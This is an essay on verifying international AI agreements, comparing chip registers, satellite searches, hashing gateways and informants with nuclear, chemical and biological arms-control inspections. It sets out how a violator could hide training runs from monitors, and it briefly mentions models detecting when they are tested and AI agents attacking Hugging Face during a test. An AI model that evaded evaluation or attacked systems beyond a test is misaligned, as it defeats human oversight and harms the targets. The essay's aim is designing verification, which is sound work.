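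Inspectors under the INF Treaty mostly used tape measures, scales, fences and cameras, which had existed for decades. After the two sides signed the treaty in December 1987, the United States created an inspection agency, and its teams were in the Soviet Union by the following July. The long delay came before the treaty, during the decades when the Soviet Union treated inspectors on its own territory as spies. In 1959 it had accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had few secrets to protect.

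Coe and Vaynman report that after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals were using secrecy largely to conceal waste and incompetence. The leaders also decided that inspectors might embarrass the army but would not change the balance of power. The American proposals had become less intrusive by then, so Gorbachev's arrival does not fully explain the change. Still, the severity of the trade-off evidently depends on who is judging it as well as on what there is to hide. Leonid Brezhnev's government had accepted satellite monitoring in 1972 without such a change of mind, because it could not have stopped the satellites.

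China has never joined a nuclear treaty that lets foreign inspectors examine its weapons. An AI agreement that relied on American inspectors in Chinese data centres would require China to accept the kind of foreign inspection that the Soviet Union put off for 40 years.

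## What could be checked in AI development

How much a Chinese data centre would have to reveal depends on what inspectors need to learn. In 2023 Baker compared AI verification with nuclear verification on this question and found no earlier study that had done so closely. The comparison covers only the training of large models on thousands of specialised chips. It also assumes that inspectors would rely on a feature built into each chip, such as a log of its work that nobody could alter without leaving a trace.

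Baker reviewed governments' objections to nuclear inspection and asked whether AI inspection would be harder to accept. Nearly every state has told the IAEA where its nuclear energy plants are, and the superpowers told each other where their missile bases were, despite objections about secrecy. Governments also objected to the cost, but by Baker's rough calculations, chip inspections would cost no more than what states already accept for nuclear material. A third objection was the lack of laws and precedents, which governments overcame in steps. IAEA safeguards at first covered only research reactors, and the superpowers let inspectors examine intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

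Baker concluded that the foreseeable problems of AI verification would be about as hard as problems that states had already managed. That is true only if engineers first develop methods that prove compliance, protect secrets and cost little. Nuclear inspectors could begin with scales and cameras, but most of the equipment needed to verify AI did not exist in 2023. The study is more useful as a list of things to build than as a forecast. Later researchers have worked through much of that list, with uneven results.

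| What inspectors observe | Closest nuclear method | Readiness for AI at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales | Accounting for uranium and plutonium | Company and export records exist; an international register is a proposal |
| Data-centre sites and power | Satellite counts of missile silos | In use for large sites, unreliable for small ones |
| Work that the chips perform | Instruments with information barriers | Small prototypes |
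| Finished models | Detection of nuclear tests | In use, but testers need access to the model |
| People who know of violations | Defectors and tips | Ready, but without an international channel |

### Counting chips

New chips are the easiest part of AI development to track. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these firms could register every AI chip and follow it to a declared data centre. Because chips are whole objects with serial numbers, inspectors could count them without the measurement errors that occur in plutonium accounting.

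Existing chips are harder to register. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The register would have to be nearly complete, because a 1 percent gap would leave out about 200,000 chips.

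Smugglers could evade the chip register by diverting chips in transit. Secret factories are less of a worry, since nobody can yet hide a plant advanced enough to make frontier chips. The register would reveal firms' customers and sales, and show each government how much compute its rival had. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC would also have to admit inspectors.

Enforcing export controls on AI chips could provide practice in verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists video inspection of data centres as a relatively established method and a check based on signal delay as a new one. For the delay check, a trusted server sends a chip a request that only that chip can answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. The check does not show what the chip is computing, and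 if the chip stops answering, inspectors cannot tell whether someone has moved it, switched it off or broken it.

### Finding data centres

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt data centre, which can power about 10,000 H100 chips, usually needs cooling towers or water chillers that look too large for the building. A 1-megawatt data centre can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better.

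Electricity records would help, but inspectors would need the power company's cooperation and would have to distinguish AI from other steady loads, such as cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has 137 known mines, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a secret cluster of even 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government was actively hiding its work. Satellites are the least contentious method because they expose little that the host could have kept secret.

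### The size of a hidden training run

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a violator wants to finish one in 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the violator needs

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.78 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips.

About 32,000 chips, at 1.4 kilowatts each, draw about 45 megawatts. A site of that size should be visible to satellites, although it would hold only about 3 percent of the million chips that may be unaccounted for. The violator's task becomes easier if any of these assumptions change.

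| Change | Chips at each site | Power at each site |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| The run lasts a year | 7,900 | 11 MW |
| Algorithms are three times as efficient | 10,700 | 15 MW |
| Algorithms are nine times as efficient | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| Nine times as efficient, and the run lasts a year | 880 | 1.2 MW |
| Ten sites, with no loss of efficiency | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| Ten sites, with twice the total hardware | 6,400 | 9 MW |

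If algorithms improve threefold a year, a 90-day run to produce the same model would need less than 10 megawatts after about 16 months. Inspectors would then be looking for a site so small that satellites often miss it.

A longer training run needs fewer chips but gives inspectors more time to find it. If they have a 5 percent chance of discovering the project each month, they have a 14 percent chance of finding it within three months and a 46 percent chance within a year. A smaller site would probably have a lower monthly chance of discovery, so the violator might still gain by going slowly.

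Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that a developer could spread a large run over many small sites, at a much higher hardware cost. To counter this, Rahman recommends chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and challenge inspections. Dispersal also gives inspectors more sites to find. If each of ten sites has an independent 20 percent chance of discovery, inspectors have an 89 percent chance of finding at least one. They would still have to show that that site's chips were part of a larger run.

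The ceiling matters as much as any of these changes. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed set a ceiling, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A 90-day run at the highest ceiling would take 320,000 chips and 450 megawatts. At the lowest, which comes from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, it would take 320 chips and 450 kilowatts. The stricter treaty would prevent more, but verifying it would depend much less on satellites and much more on chip registers, informants and access to buildings.

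### Checking what the chips do

An inspector who has found a data centre doesn't know whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in the chips, taps on the cables between them, sensors that measure signals such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Chip features could give the fullest record, but China would have to trust chips that American companies had designed. Engineers could add some taps and sensors to existing chips. A power meter, for example, could show that a data centre was using far more electricity than its declared work required.

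Inspectors could use hashes to check the work without seeing it. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a piece of data, and any change to the data changes the hash. The operator keeps the full record of what the data centre did and gives inspectors only the hashes. Later the inspectors pick some at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a separate computer cluster that both sides guard. That cluster repeats the calculation and reports only whether the result matches, so the data stays hidden from inspectors, as with the information barriers for warheads.

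*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would hash everything entering and leaving a data centre. Optical splitters would let the operator see exactly what the inspectors receive, so neither side would have to trust a processor made by the other. The gateway would also rewrite message headers and adjust timing, because an operator could hide information in either. If one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one false record.

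The gateway is only a design so far, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. It would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out through the cables, but it would not prevent the training itself, and guards would still have to watch the building for other ways out. Repeating an AI calculation exactly is also difficult, because the same model can give slightly different outputs each time it runs. An operator could hide data in those differences.

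Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two small prototype projects that were under way after the open letter of July 2026. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that taps the network and repeats calculations on a single rack (one cabinet of servers) of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a testbed on racks of H100s. A government-funded team tries to defeat Lucid's methods, controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. The paper is the builders' own account and includes no results. The run in the example would fill hundreds of racks.

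If these methods fail, inspectors can have the operator switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator can cut the power to a whole data centre from a single point, and inspectors can easily confirm that it stays off. But this would also shut down the existing models that run on the same chips, which most proposals would leave in use.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) also considers verification workable and expects that research done now will reduce its cost and the security concerns it raises. However, Harack sees severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons. Methods designed for data centres would therefore do little to help verify the understanding on human control of military operations that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen.

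### Testing models and relying on informants

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and the international monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's known tests. Training an AI model produces no such signal, so outsiders have to use the model to learn what it can do, as independent testers already do with released models. If a country's models improved more than its declared chips and methods would allow, inspectors would have a reason to investigate.

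*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) treats such a gain as a warning, not proof. A model's abilities are hard to predict, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. A developer could also keep its best model private. Basic tests require only sending the model questions and reading its answers, so they can be run without exposing the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to copy the model.

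Using informants to detect violations requires no new technology. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and it has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests that an AI programme could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families. Baker and colleagues would keep reports private and restrict them to violations to limit the exposure of trade secrets.

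The value of informants depends on how many people know about a violation. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project known to 200 people would have an 87 percent chance of being reported that year, while one known to 20 people would have an 18 percent chance. A government could lower these chances by frightening its scientists, and a project could lower them by replacing most of its scientists with AI.

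### Verifying limits on research

Nuclear treaties offer little guidance on how to check a research ban like the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The 2015 deal with Iran banned computer simulations of nuclear explosions, which is close to a research ban, but it set out no special procedure for checking compliance.

Scher's 2026 paper leaves open which research a treaty should ban. It cites a study of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had created about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100s. Eight H100s draw about 11 kilowatts at the rate used above, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually need more chips to find out which ones are useful. Inspectors have a better chance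 of detecting the research at that stage.

The paper lists 28 possible measures. At declared companies, AI systems could read research code and report only suspected violations. Inspectors could also work on site full time, as American regulators have done at every US nuclear power station since 1978. For secret projects, Scher relies mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Inspectors might also demand access at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand such inspections at any facility, but no member has ever used it.

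One of the more promising measures would have inspectors review the code for training runs on declared chips and look for methods that nobody knew when the treaty began. This would make secret discoveries less useful, because a team that secretly invented a better algorithm on a few chips could not use it on a large declared cluster without revealing it. The measure would not help if the team also had a large secret data centre, and Scher considers such data centres the hardest problem.

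Automation makes that problem worse. A secret project today needs chips and rare experts, but once AI systems can do the research, it will need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Inspectors could check what tasks such models were given on declared chips, but they would have much less help from informants.

Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut the total effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The measures would also give a government powers to search researchers' computers and monitor their work, which it could abuse by targeting its critics. Scher is unsure how easy it would be to verify a research ban, but the limits on chips look considerably easier to check.

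### Data centres and missile bases

Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that governments will refuse inspections that reveal too much beyond whether they are complying. There is a good argument that a data centre would reveal less than a missile base. Soviet and American officers let the other side's inspectors stand beside covered warheads, but someone inspecting a data centre might never have to enter the room where the chips are. A data centre's whole output is already digital, so it can be hashed, which a warhead cannot be. A data centre's location is also less sensitive than that of a missile that has to survive a first strike, and satellites have usually found it already.

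The opposing argument is that inspecting AI development could give away more than inspecting missiles does. An inspector can't build a missile just from seeing one, but anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. A faulty or rigged inspection device could give a rival a system that had cost billions of dollars, or let the rival sabotage it. The same data centre may also hold customers' private data and military work. If governments threaten each other's AI projects, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to, a precise plan of the site would show a rival what to attack.

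Each argument is right about a different kind of inspection. Counting chips and measuring a building's power use probably exposes fewer secrets than a visit to a missile base did. Checking the work the chips do could expose many more if the monitoring equipment failed, and no public test has yet shown how likely that is. Gan's model of an AI pause includes the resources needed for monitoring but not this danger, so an agreement could fail sooner than the model's dates suggest.

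Testers can measure how fast a device could leak information. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, contains 8 × 10¹² bits. A flaw that leaked 1,000 bits a second would take about 250 years to release the whole model, and one that leaked a million bits a second would take about three months. But even the slower leak could release a page describing a new training method in less than half a minute, so a device might protect a model well enough but not the ideas behind it.

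The United States and the Soviet Union once settled a similar dispute by experiment. In August and September 1988, American and Soviet scientists used their own instruments to measure a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1974, came into force in 1990 with new verification rules. An AI version of the experiment could use a data centre with a few thousand chips and no real secrets. Chinese and American engineers would take turns as hosts and inspectors. The hosts would try to hide a training run of an agreed size, and the inspectors would try to steal a model and a page of text planted for the test.

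If both sides kept failing, there would be a stronger case for opening data centres to inspectors than there ever was for opening missile bases. If the inspectors got the page but not the model, governments might accept checks on ordinary commercial work while keeping their research clusters closed or switched off. If the inspectors got the model, an agreement would have to rely on chip counts, power readings and informants.

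A search exercise could show how much access inspectors need. An independent body could choose 50 data centres of between one and 10 megawatts, disguise some of them, and ask several teams to find them from outside. It would count false alarms as well as successes. A higher success rate would mean that a treaty could require less inspection inside data centres.

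## Can dangerous uses be separated from ordinary industry?

Inspectors who find a site and get inside still have to judge whether the work there is legal. After the First World War, Allied inspectors in Germany had orders to distinguish general machinery from machinery for making weapons, but many machines could do both. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) recounts that one firm, Rheinmetall, made artillery under the guise of railway work.

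Governments later banned biological and chemical weapons, which rely on the same science and equipment as medicines and plastics. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it for almost two decades. Inspectors do visit private factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, and the American chemical industry lobbied for the treaty.

### A ban without inspectors

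President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and added toxins, the poisons that living things produce, in February 1970. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the United States destroyed its stockpile over the next three years. The country therefore gave up little by signing the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials saw little military use in biological weapons and assumed that the Soviet Union had few reasons to cheat. The Soviet Union would not accept on-site inspection, and Vaynman and Volpe report that the negotiators deliberately left verification out.

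The Americans had misjudged Soviet motives. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to build a much larger programme to between 1969 and 1971. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and its scientists used the promise of better weapons to win support for genetic engineering. The United States may have helped them by running a deception campaign in the late 1960s, which implied that it had a secret germ-weapons programme. This may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans never ended their weapons work, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Inspections could have helped the United States prove that it had ended this work.

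Much of the Soviet bioweapons work took place in Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts nearly 50 institutes and plants that worked on weapons under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences, and the health and agriculture ministries. Wasil and colleagues say Biopreparat had more than 50,000 staff and stockpiled anthrax and smallpox.

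In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The American biologist Matthew Meselson, who had once found that explanation plausible, took a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. The team showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory, and that livestock had died farther downwind in the same direction. They estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped.

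Inspectors could not control germs by tracking quantities, as the IAEA does with plutonium, because a tiny sample can be grown into a large stock. With enough nutrients, bacteria that doubled every hour would grow from one gram to a tonne in 20 hours. A government can destroy all but one vial of its stockpile and then regrow it.

Two senior scientists who defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992, revealed the size of the programme to Western governments. President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the violation in 1992. According to Zilinskas, Russian officials under Vladimir Putin have gone back to claiming that the work was purely defensive.

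Government experts began to study ways to check compliance with the convention in 1991, and from 1995 diplomats negotiated a protocol with declarations and visits. The United States rejected it in July 2001. Wasil and colleagues describe two American objections, that visits could expose companies' secrets and that they would not catch violators. Ambassador Donald Mahley said that a violator could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". Visits can be both too intrusive and too weak, because the rules that protect a company's secrets also give a violator places to hide.

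A Defense Department project supported the second objection. In 1999 and 2000 it built a small germ plant in Nevada for about $1.6 million, using equipment bought on the open market, and grew a harmless relative of the anthrax bacterium. European governments still wanted the protocol, because even imperfect visits would have made cheating riskier. In place of visits, members have agreed since 1987 to send each other annual reports on laboratories, defensive research and disease outbreaks, but only about half do so. The convention's support unit had three full-time staff in 2024.

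### How the chemical treaty sorts an industry

The chemical treaty bans weapons by purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations, which implement the treaty in the United States, define a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. This definition covers poisons that nobody has invented yet, but inspectors can't tell from it where to go, so the treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and a fourth category for other organic chemicals.

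| Category | Example | When a country must declare a plant | When inspectors may make routine visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent with almost no civilian use | At nearly any level of production; a country may hold one tonne in total | At any declared plant |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | Above 1 tonne a year, less for the most toxic | Above 10 tonnes, less for the most toxic |
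| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a gas in the First World War | Above 30 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Thousands of ordinary products | Above 200 tonnes a year, or 30 for some types | Above 200 tonnes |

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an agency in The Hague, compare a plant's records with its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. When they take samples, they can set their instruments to report only chemicals relevant to the treaty, so the owner's other products stay secret.

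Before the pandemic, the OPCW inspected about 240 industrial sites a year out of roughly 4,900 that were open to inspection. If every site were equally likely to be chosen, a plant would have a 5 percent chance of a visit each year and a 40 percent chance over a decade. But the OPCW visits Schedule 2 plants more often, so an ordinary factory's chances are lower.

Members can demand a challenge inspection of an undeclared site, but none ever has. The accused country cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council, within 12 hours, can stop the inspection. But the host can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site, and it can then use managed access to limit what they see. Governments are probably reluctant to demand an inspection largely because, if it found nothing, they would be embarrassed and might have exposed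 an informant.

Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and have destroyed all of it under OPCW supervision. According to PolicyRisk's *Chemical and Biological Weapons*, the United States finished last, on 7 July 2023, more than a decade after the final deadline.

Declarations only help if they are honest. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. Its forces kept using sarin and chlorine, and in 2021 the OPCW suspended some of its rights under the convention. Bashar al-Assad's government had declared 27 sites. After it fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the weapons programme.

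Britain and several allies blamed Russia for attacks with Novichok nerve agents on the former spy Sergei Skripal in 2018 and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian troops had also used chemical weapons in Ukraine. The OPCW at first called the evidence "insufficiently substantiated". It later found CS, a riot-control gas that the treaty forbids in war, in samples that Ukraine supplied, but did not say who had used it.

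The treaty's definition of chemical weapons by purpose covers chemicals that its schedules leave out. Chlorine is on no schedule because water companies and factories use so much of it, so a chlorine bomb is illegal only under that definition. Novichok agents were missing from the schedules until members added them in 2019, the first change to the schedules since the treaty came into force 22 years earlier.

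### Why the chemical industry agreed

American companies feared that inspections would expose trade secrets, cost money, make them liable under new laws, and disrupt their exports, according to FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. They came to accept inspections partly because they were already used to inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe note that chemical plants had long reported to domestic regulators on safety and pollution. Most of their processes were also old enough that a competitor would learn little from a visit.

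Companies also helped to write the rules on confidential information. In 1993 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged that some risk to trade secrets was unavoidable but that companies could reduce it by preparing. The treaty restricts trade in some scheduled chemicals with nonmembers, and the industry's American trade association estimated that staying out could lose companies about $600 million in exports a year. The association lobbied the Senate, which approved the treaty 74 to 26 in April 1997. Congress still let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis.

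Drug and biotechnology companies had more to lose, and they openly opposed inspections. Their most valuable secrets were often strains and processes still in development, and a visitor might learn enough to copy them.

### Two scales for dual-use technology

Vaynman and Volpe have a general theory of when arms control treaties work. Inspections may reveal too much, and in their theory this risk depends on two properties of the technology. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use, which depends on what the equipment looks like, how developers make it, how its owners deploy it and how fast they could convert it. If the two uses look alike, outsiders need closer inspection to detect cheating. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If both use it widely, inspectors who come to check one weapon can learn about many others.

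Agreement should be easiest when a technology has few uses and its military and civilian forms are easy to tell apart. It should be hardest when the technology has many uses and those forms are hard to tell apart, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone". In between, states can accept close inspection of a niche technology such as nuclear power, or monitor widespread but easily identified weapons such as warships from outside.

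Vaynman and Volpe tested their argument on 24 technologies, split into 29 cases because some changed over time. Long-range rockets became easier to control. In 1964 the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, but a few years later it was putting its missiles in silos. Vaynman and Volpe think this change helped make SALT I possible, independently of any improvement in satellites, though the two effects are hard to separate because both changes happened at the same time. Spacecraft became harder to control. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Of the five cases in the dead zone, only biotechnology has a treaty.

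| Technology | Military and civilian uses | Role in the armed forces | Role in the economy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Narrow | NPT, with inspections |
| Chemical | Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Wide | Ban with inspections |
| Biological | Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Wide | Ban without inspections |
| AI | Hard to tell apart | Becoming wide | Wide | None |

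Vaynman and Volpe give chemical and biological technology the same ratings on both scales, so the scales cannot explain why only the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors. They say military concerns mattered more in the chemical talks and commercial concerns mattered more in the biological talks. That is plausible, but they already knew the outcomes when they proposed it, and they rated the technologies themselves.

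Commercial secrets also cannot explain why the 1972 biological weapons treaty had no inspections. Scientists had no practical method of genetic engineering until 1973, and the biotechnology industry that later fought the protocol hardly existed. The Soviet Union's refusal to accept inspections mattered more. Moscow accepted mandatory inspections for chemical weapons only in 1987, under Mikhail Gorbachev, so a chemical treaty signed in 1972 would probably have had no inspectors. The two treaties therefore differ partly because Soviet policy changed between Brezhnev and Gorbachev.

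### Is AI more like germs or chemicals?

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone, because the signs of a system's purpose lie deep in its code and revealing the code might expose other weapons. Armed forces also use AI much more broadly than they ever used nerve gas or germs. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American plan to have AI analyse data for commanders across all the forces, with links to nuclear command. Defence contractors have also formed partnerships with leading AI companies, so a commercial model that inspectors examine might be part of a weapons system.

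Vaynman and Volpe would limit behaviour instead, as the 1925 Geneva Protocol did by banning the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their possession. An attack is usually easier for outsiders to detect than a laboratory, but only after it has done harm.

AI most resembles biology once a model exists. Like a vial of bacteria, a model is small, and anyone with one copy can make more. Defensive work also looks like offensive work. Teaching a model to find software flaws helps a company repair them and an attacker exploit them, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during what was supposed to be a test. A government could hide a weapons project in such work, as the Soviet Union hid one in drug research. Checking the model itself may not help. Fujimoto and Benz note that arms control inspectors rely on physical measurements that each side's experts can repeat, and that no method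 yet reliably shows what harm an AI system will do. The newest methods are also the most valuable ones at AI companies, as they are at biotechnology companies.

AI looks more like heavy industry at the training stage. A frontier model needs thousands of specialised chips, whereas the Nevada project needed $1.6 million and a small building. There are also far fewer places to inspect than in the chemical industry. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted just over 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Even if that number has since grown tenfold, inspectors could examine every one of those training runs with about as many visits as the OPCW makes in a year, which cover only a small share of chemical plants.

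The chemical weapons treaty is therefore the better model for controlling the training of AI models, while the biological weapons treaty shows the risk of introducing that control too late. If an agreement took effect only after many people had dangerous models, it would have to control copies of them, and nobody has managed to do that with germs.

### Could a threshold work like a schedule?

Several AI proposals include a compute threshold that, like the 30-tonne threshold for phosgene, determines when companies must declare their work and helps inspectors decide where to look. But chemical schedules also list specific substances, such as sarin, that a laboratory can identify in a sample. The number of operations in a training run doesn't show whether the resulting model will forecast the weather or break into banks' computers.

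Chemical thresholds also stay meaningful over time, because one tonne of thiodiglycol will never make more than 1.3 tonnes of mustard gas. A fixed compute threshold allows more capable models as algorithms improve, so an AI treaty could not leave its lists unchanged for 22 years, as the OPCW's members did.

A threshold on capability, such as the limits on self-copying and cyberattacks that Finke mentions, would be closer to listing a controlled chemical. But inspectors could test for these capabilities only after training, and some models would be like chemical precursors, harmless as they stand but dangerous after a little more training.

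The two kinds of threshold would work better together. Developers would have to declare training runs above the compute threshold and open them to inspectors, and test results would determine which finished models fall under the strictest rules. The definition by purpose, which makes a chlorine bomb illegal, would be much harder to copy. A company that holds 500 tonnes of a precursor has to explain what it is for, but asking the same of a company with a general-purpose model would reveal little, because the model is meant for almost any use.

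Such a scheme would need the companies' help, and AI developers lack some of the reasons chemical firms had to give it. The outside auditors in September's White House accord and the evaluators now working inside Anthropic are a start, but both are voluntary. Chemical firms had answered to regulators for decades before foreign inspectors arrived. But if members sold advanced chips only to each other, as the draft by Scher and colleagues proposes, AI companies might lobby to join, as chemical exporters did in 1997.

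Independent testers could find out whether a compute threshold separates dangerous models from harmless ones. They would agree on a list of dangerous abilities and test models of every size, including small ones that others had modified. Each year they would count the models above the threshold that have none of the listed abilities, to measure how much ordinary industry the rule would burden. They would also record how long after an ability first appears in a large model it appears in one trained below the threshold. If the lag is three years or more, the parties would have time to revise the threshold, and it could serve much of the purpose of a schedule. If the lag is six months, controlling large training runs would delay the danger only briefly, and AI would be closer to the biological case.

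Inspectors could also try to sort training runs without seeing the finished models. Developers would supply records, with trade secrets removed, from 100 runs for drug design, finding software flaws and general assistants. If the inspectors could reliably identify the runs that produced dangerous abilities, dangerous uses of AI would be easier to distinguish from ordinary ones than Vaynman and Volpe expect. If they did no better than chance until they saw the full code and data, companies would have the same reason to refuse inspections that biotechnology firms had in 2001.

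## Can the spread of a dangerous technology be stopped?

Companies that opened their records to inspectors would want assurance that competitors outside the treaty could not continue the same work. An agreement between the United States and China alone would leave every other country free to build what the two had given up. Nuclear weapons spread much less than experts expected, so people who want to keep dangerous AI in few hands often start by asking how that happened.

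President Kennedy said on 21 March 1963 that by 1970 "there may be 10 nuclear powers instead of four" (Time, *Week of Mar. 29, 1963*). His guess for 1975 was 15 or 20, according to Realtime1960s, a site that summarises the news of the period. Carl Robichaud's essay in Asterisk magazine gives the better-known range of 15 to 25. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

Kennedy was arguing for a test ban and had reason to stress the danger, so comparing his forecast with the outcome may overstate what nonproliferation achieved. He relied on a secret study by Robert McNamara, which named eight countries that might get the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them eventually built the bomb, as did Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on the list. South Africa later dismantled its six weapons, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine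 gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil.

Robichaud estimates that two dozen countries keep some of the skills and equipment they would need to build a nuclear bomb, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Most governments that could have built the bomb decided against it, and historians disagree about why.

### A bargain between unequal members

The United States and the Soviet Union each lost influence when an ally got its own bomb, as France did in 1960 and China in 1964. Coe and Vaynman argued in 2015 that this experience led the superpowers to collude to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They would jointly coerce the few countries that held out, which they could sustain only if most others complied voluntarily. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fears of a West German bomb and to the nuclear parity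 that made both superpowers want stability in Europe.

West Germany was a main obstacle in the negotiations. The United States had proposed a jointly run NATO nuclear fleet, and the Soviet Union would not sign a treaty that let West Germans share control of nuclear weapons. After the Johnson administration dropped the plan, the two countries submitted identical draft treaties in Geneva in August 1967.

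The other countries then bargained for better terms. They were promised help with civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers committed to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament, though without a deadline. They also limited the treaty to 25 years, after which members would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely, and the countries without the bomb lost much of their leverage as a result.

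Many states disliked the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) from the start. Argentina called it "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. India refused to sign, and France and China stayed out until 1992. Robichaud compares the early NPT to a white picket fence, because it marked a boundary but could not stop anyone from crossing it.

### Did the treaty do the work?

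CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that no country has managed to build a bomb while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, and that only North Korea has left the treaty. This is a good record, but it would look much the same if the countries in the treaty had never wanted a bomb.

Statistical studies have not settled whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reduces proliferation. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* counts 13 studies. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The main difficulty is that governments chose whether to join, and the data look the same for those that had no interest in the bomb, those that gave up their plans under pressure, and the few whose leaders later regretted their predecessors'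 decision to join.

Comparing the treaty's members with nonmembers can mislead. Suppose that governments that want a bomb pursue it in 10 percent of years and other governments do so in 1 percent, whether or not they have joined the treaty. If 63 percent of nonmembers and 1.6 percent of members want a bomb, nonmembers will pursue it in an average of 6.7 percent of years and members in 1.1 percent. The treaty would appear to cut proliferation by more than four-fifths even though it had changed no government's behaviour.

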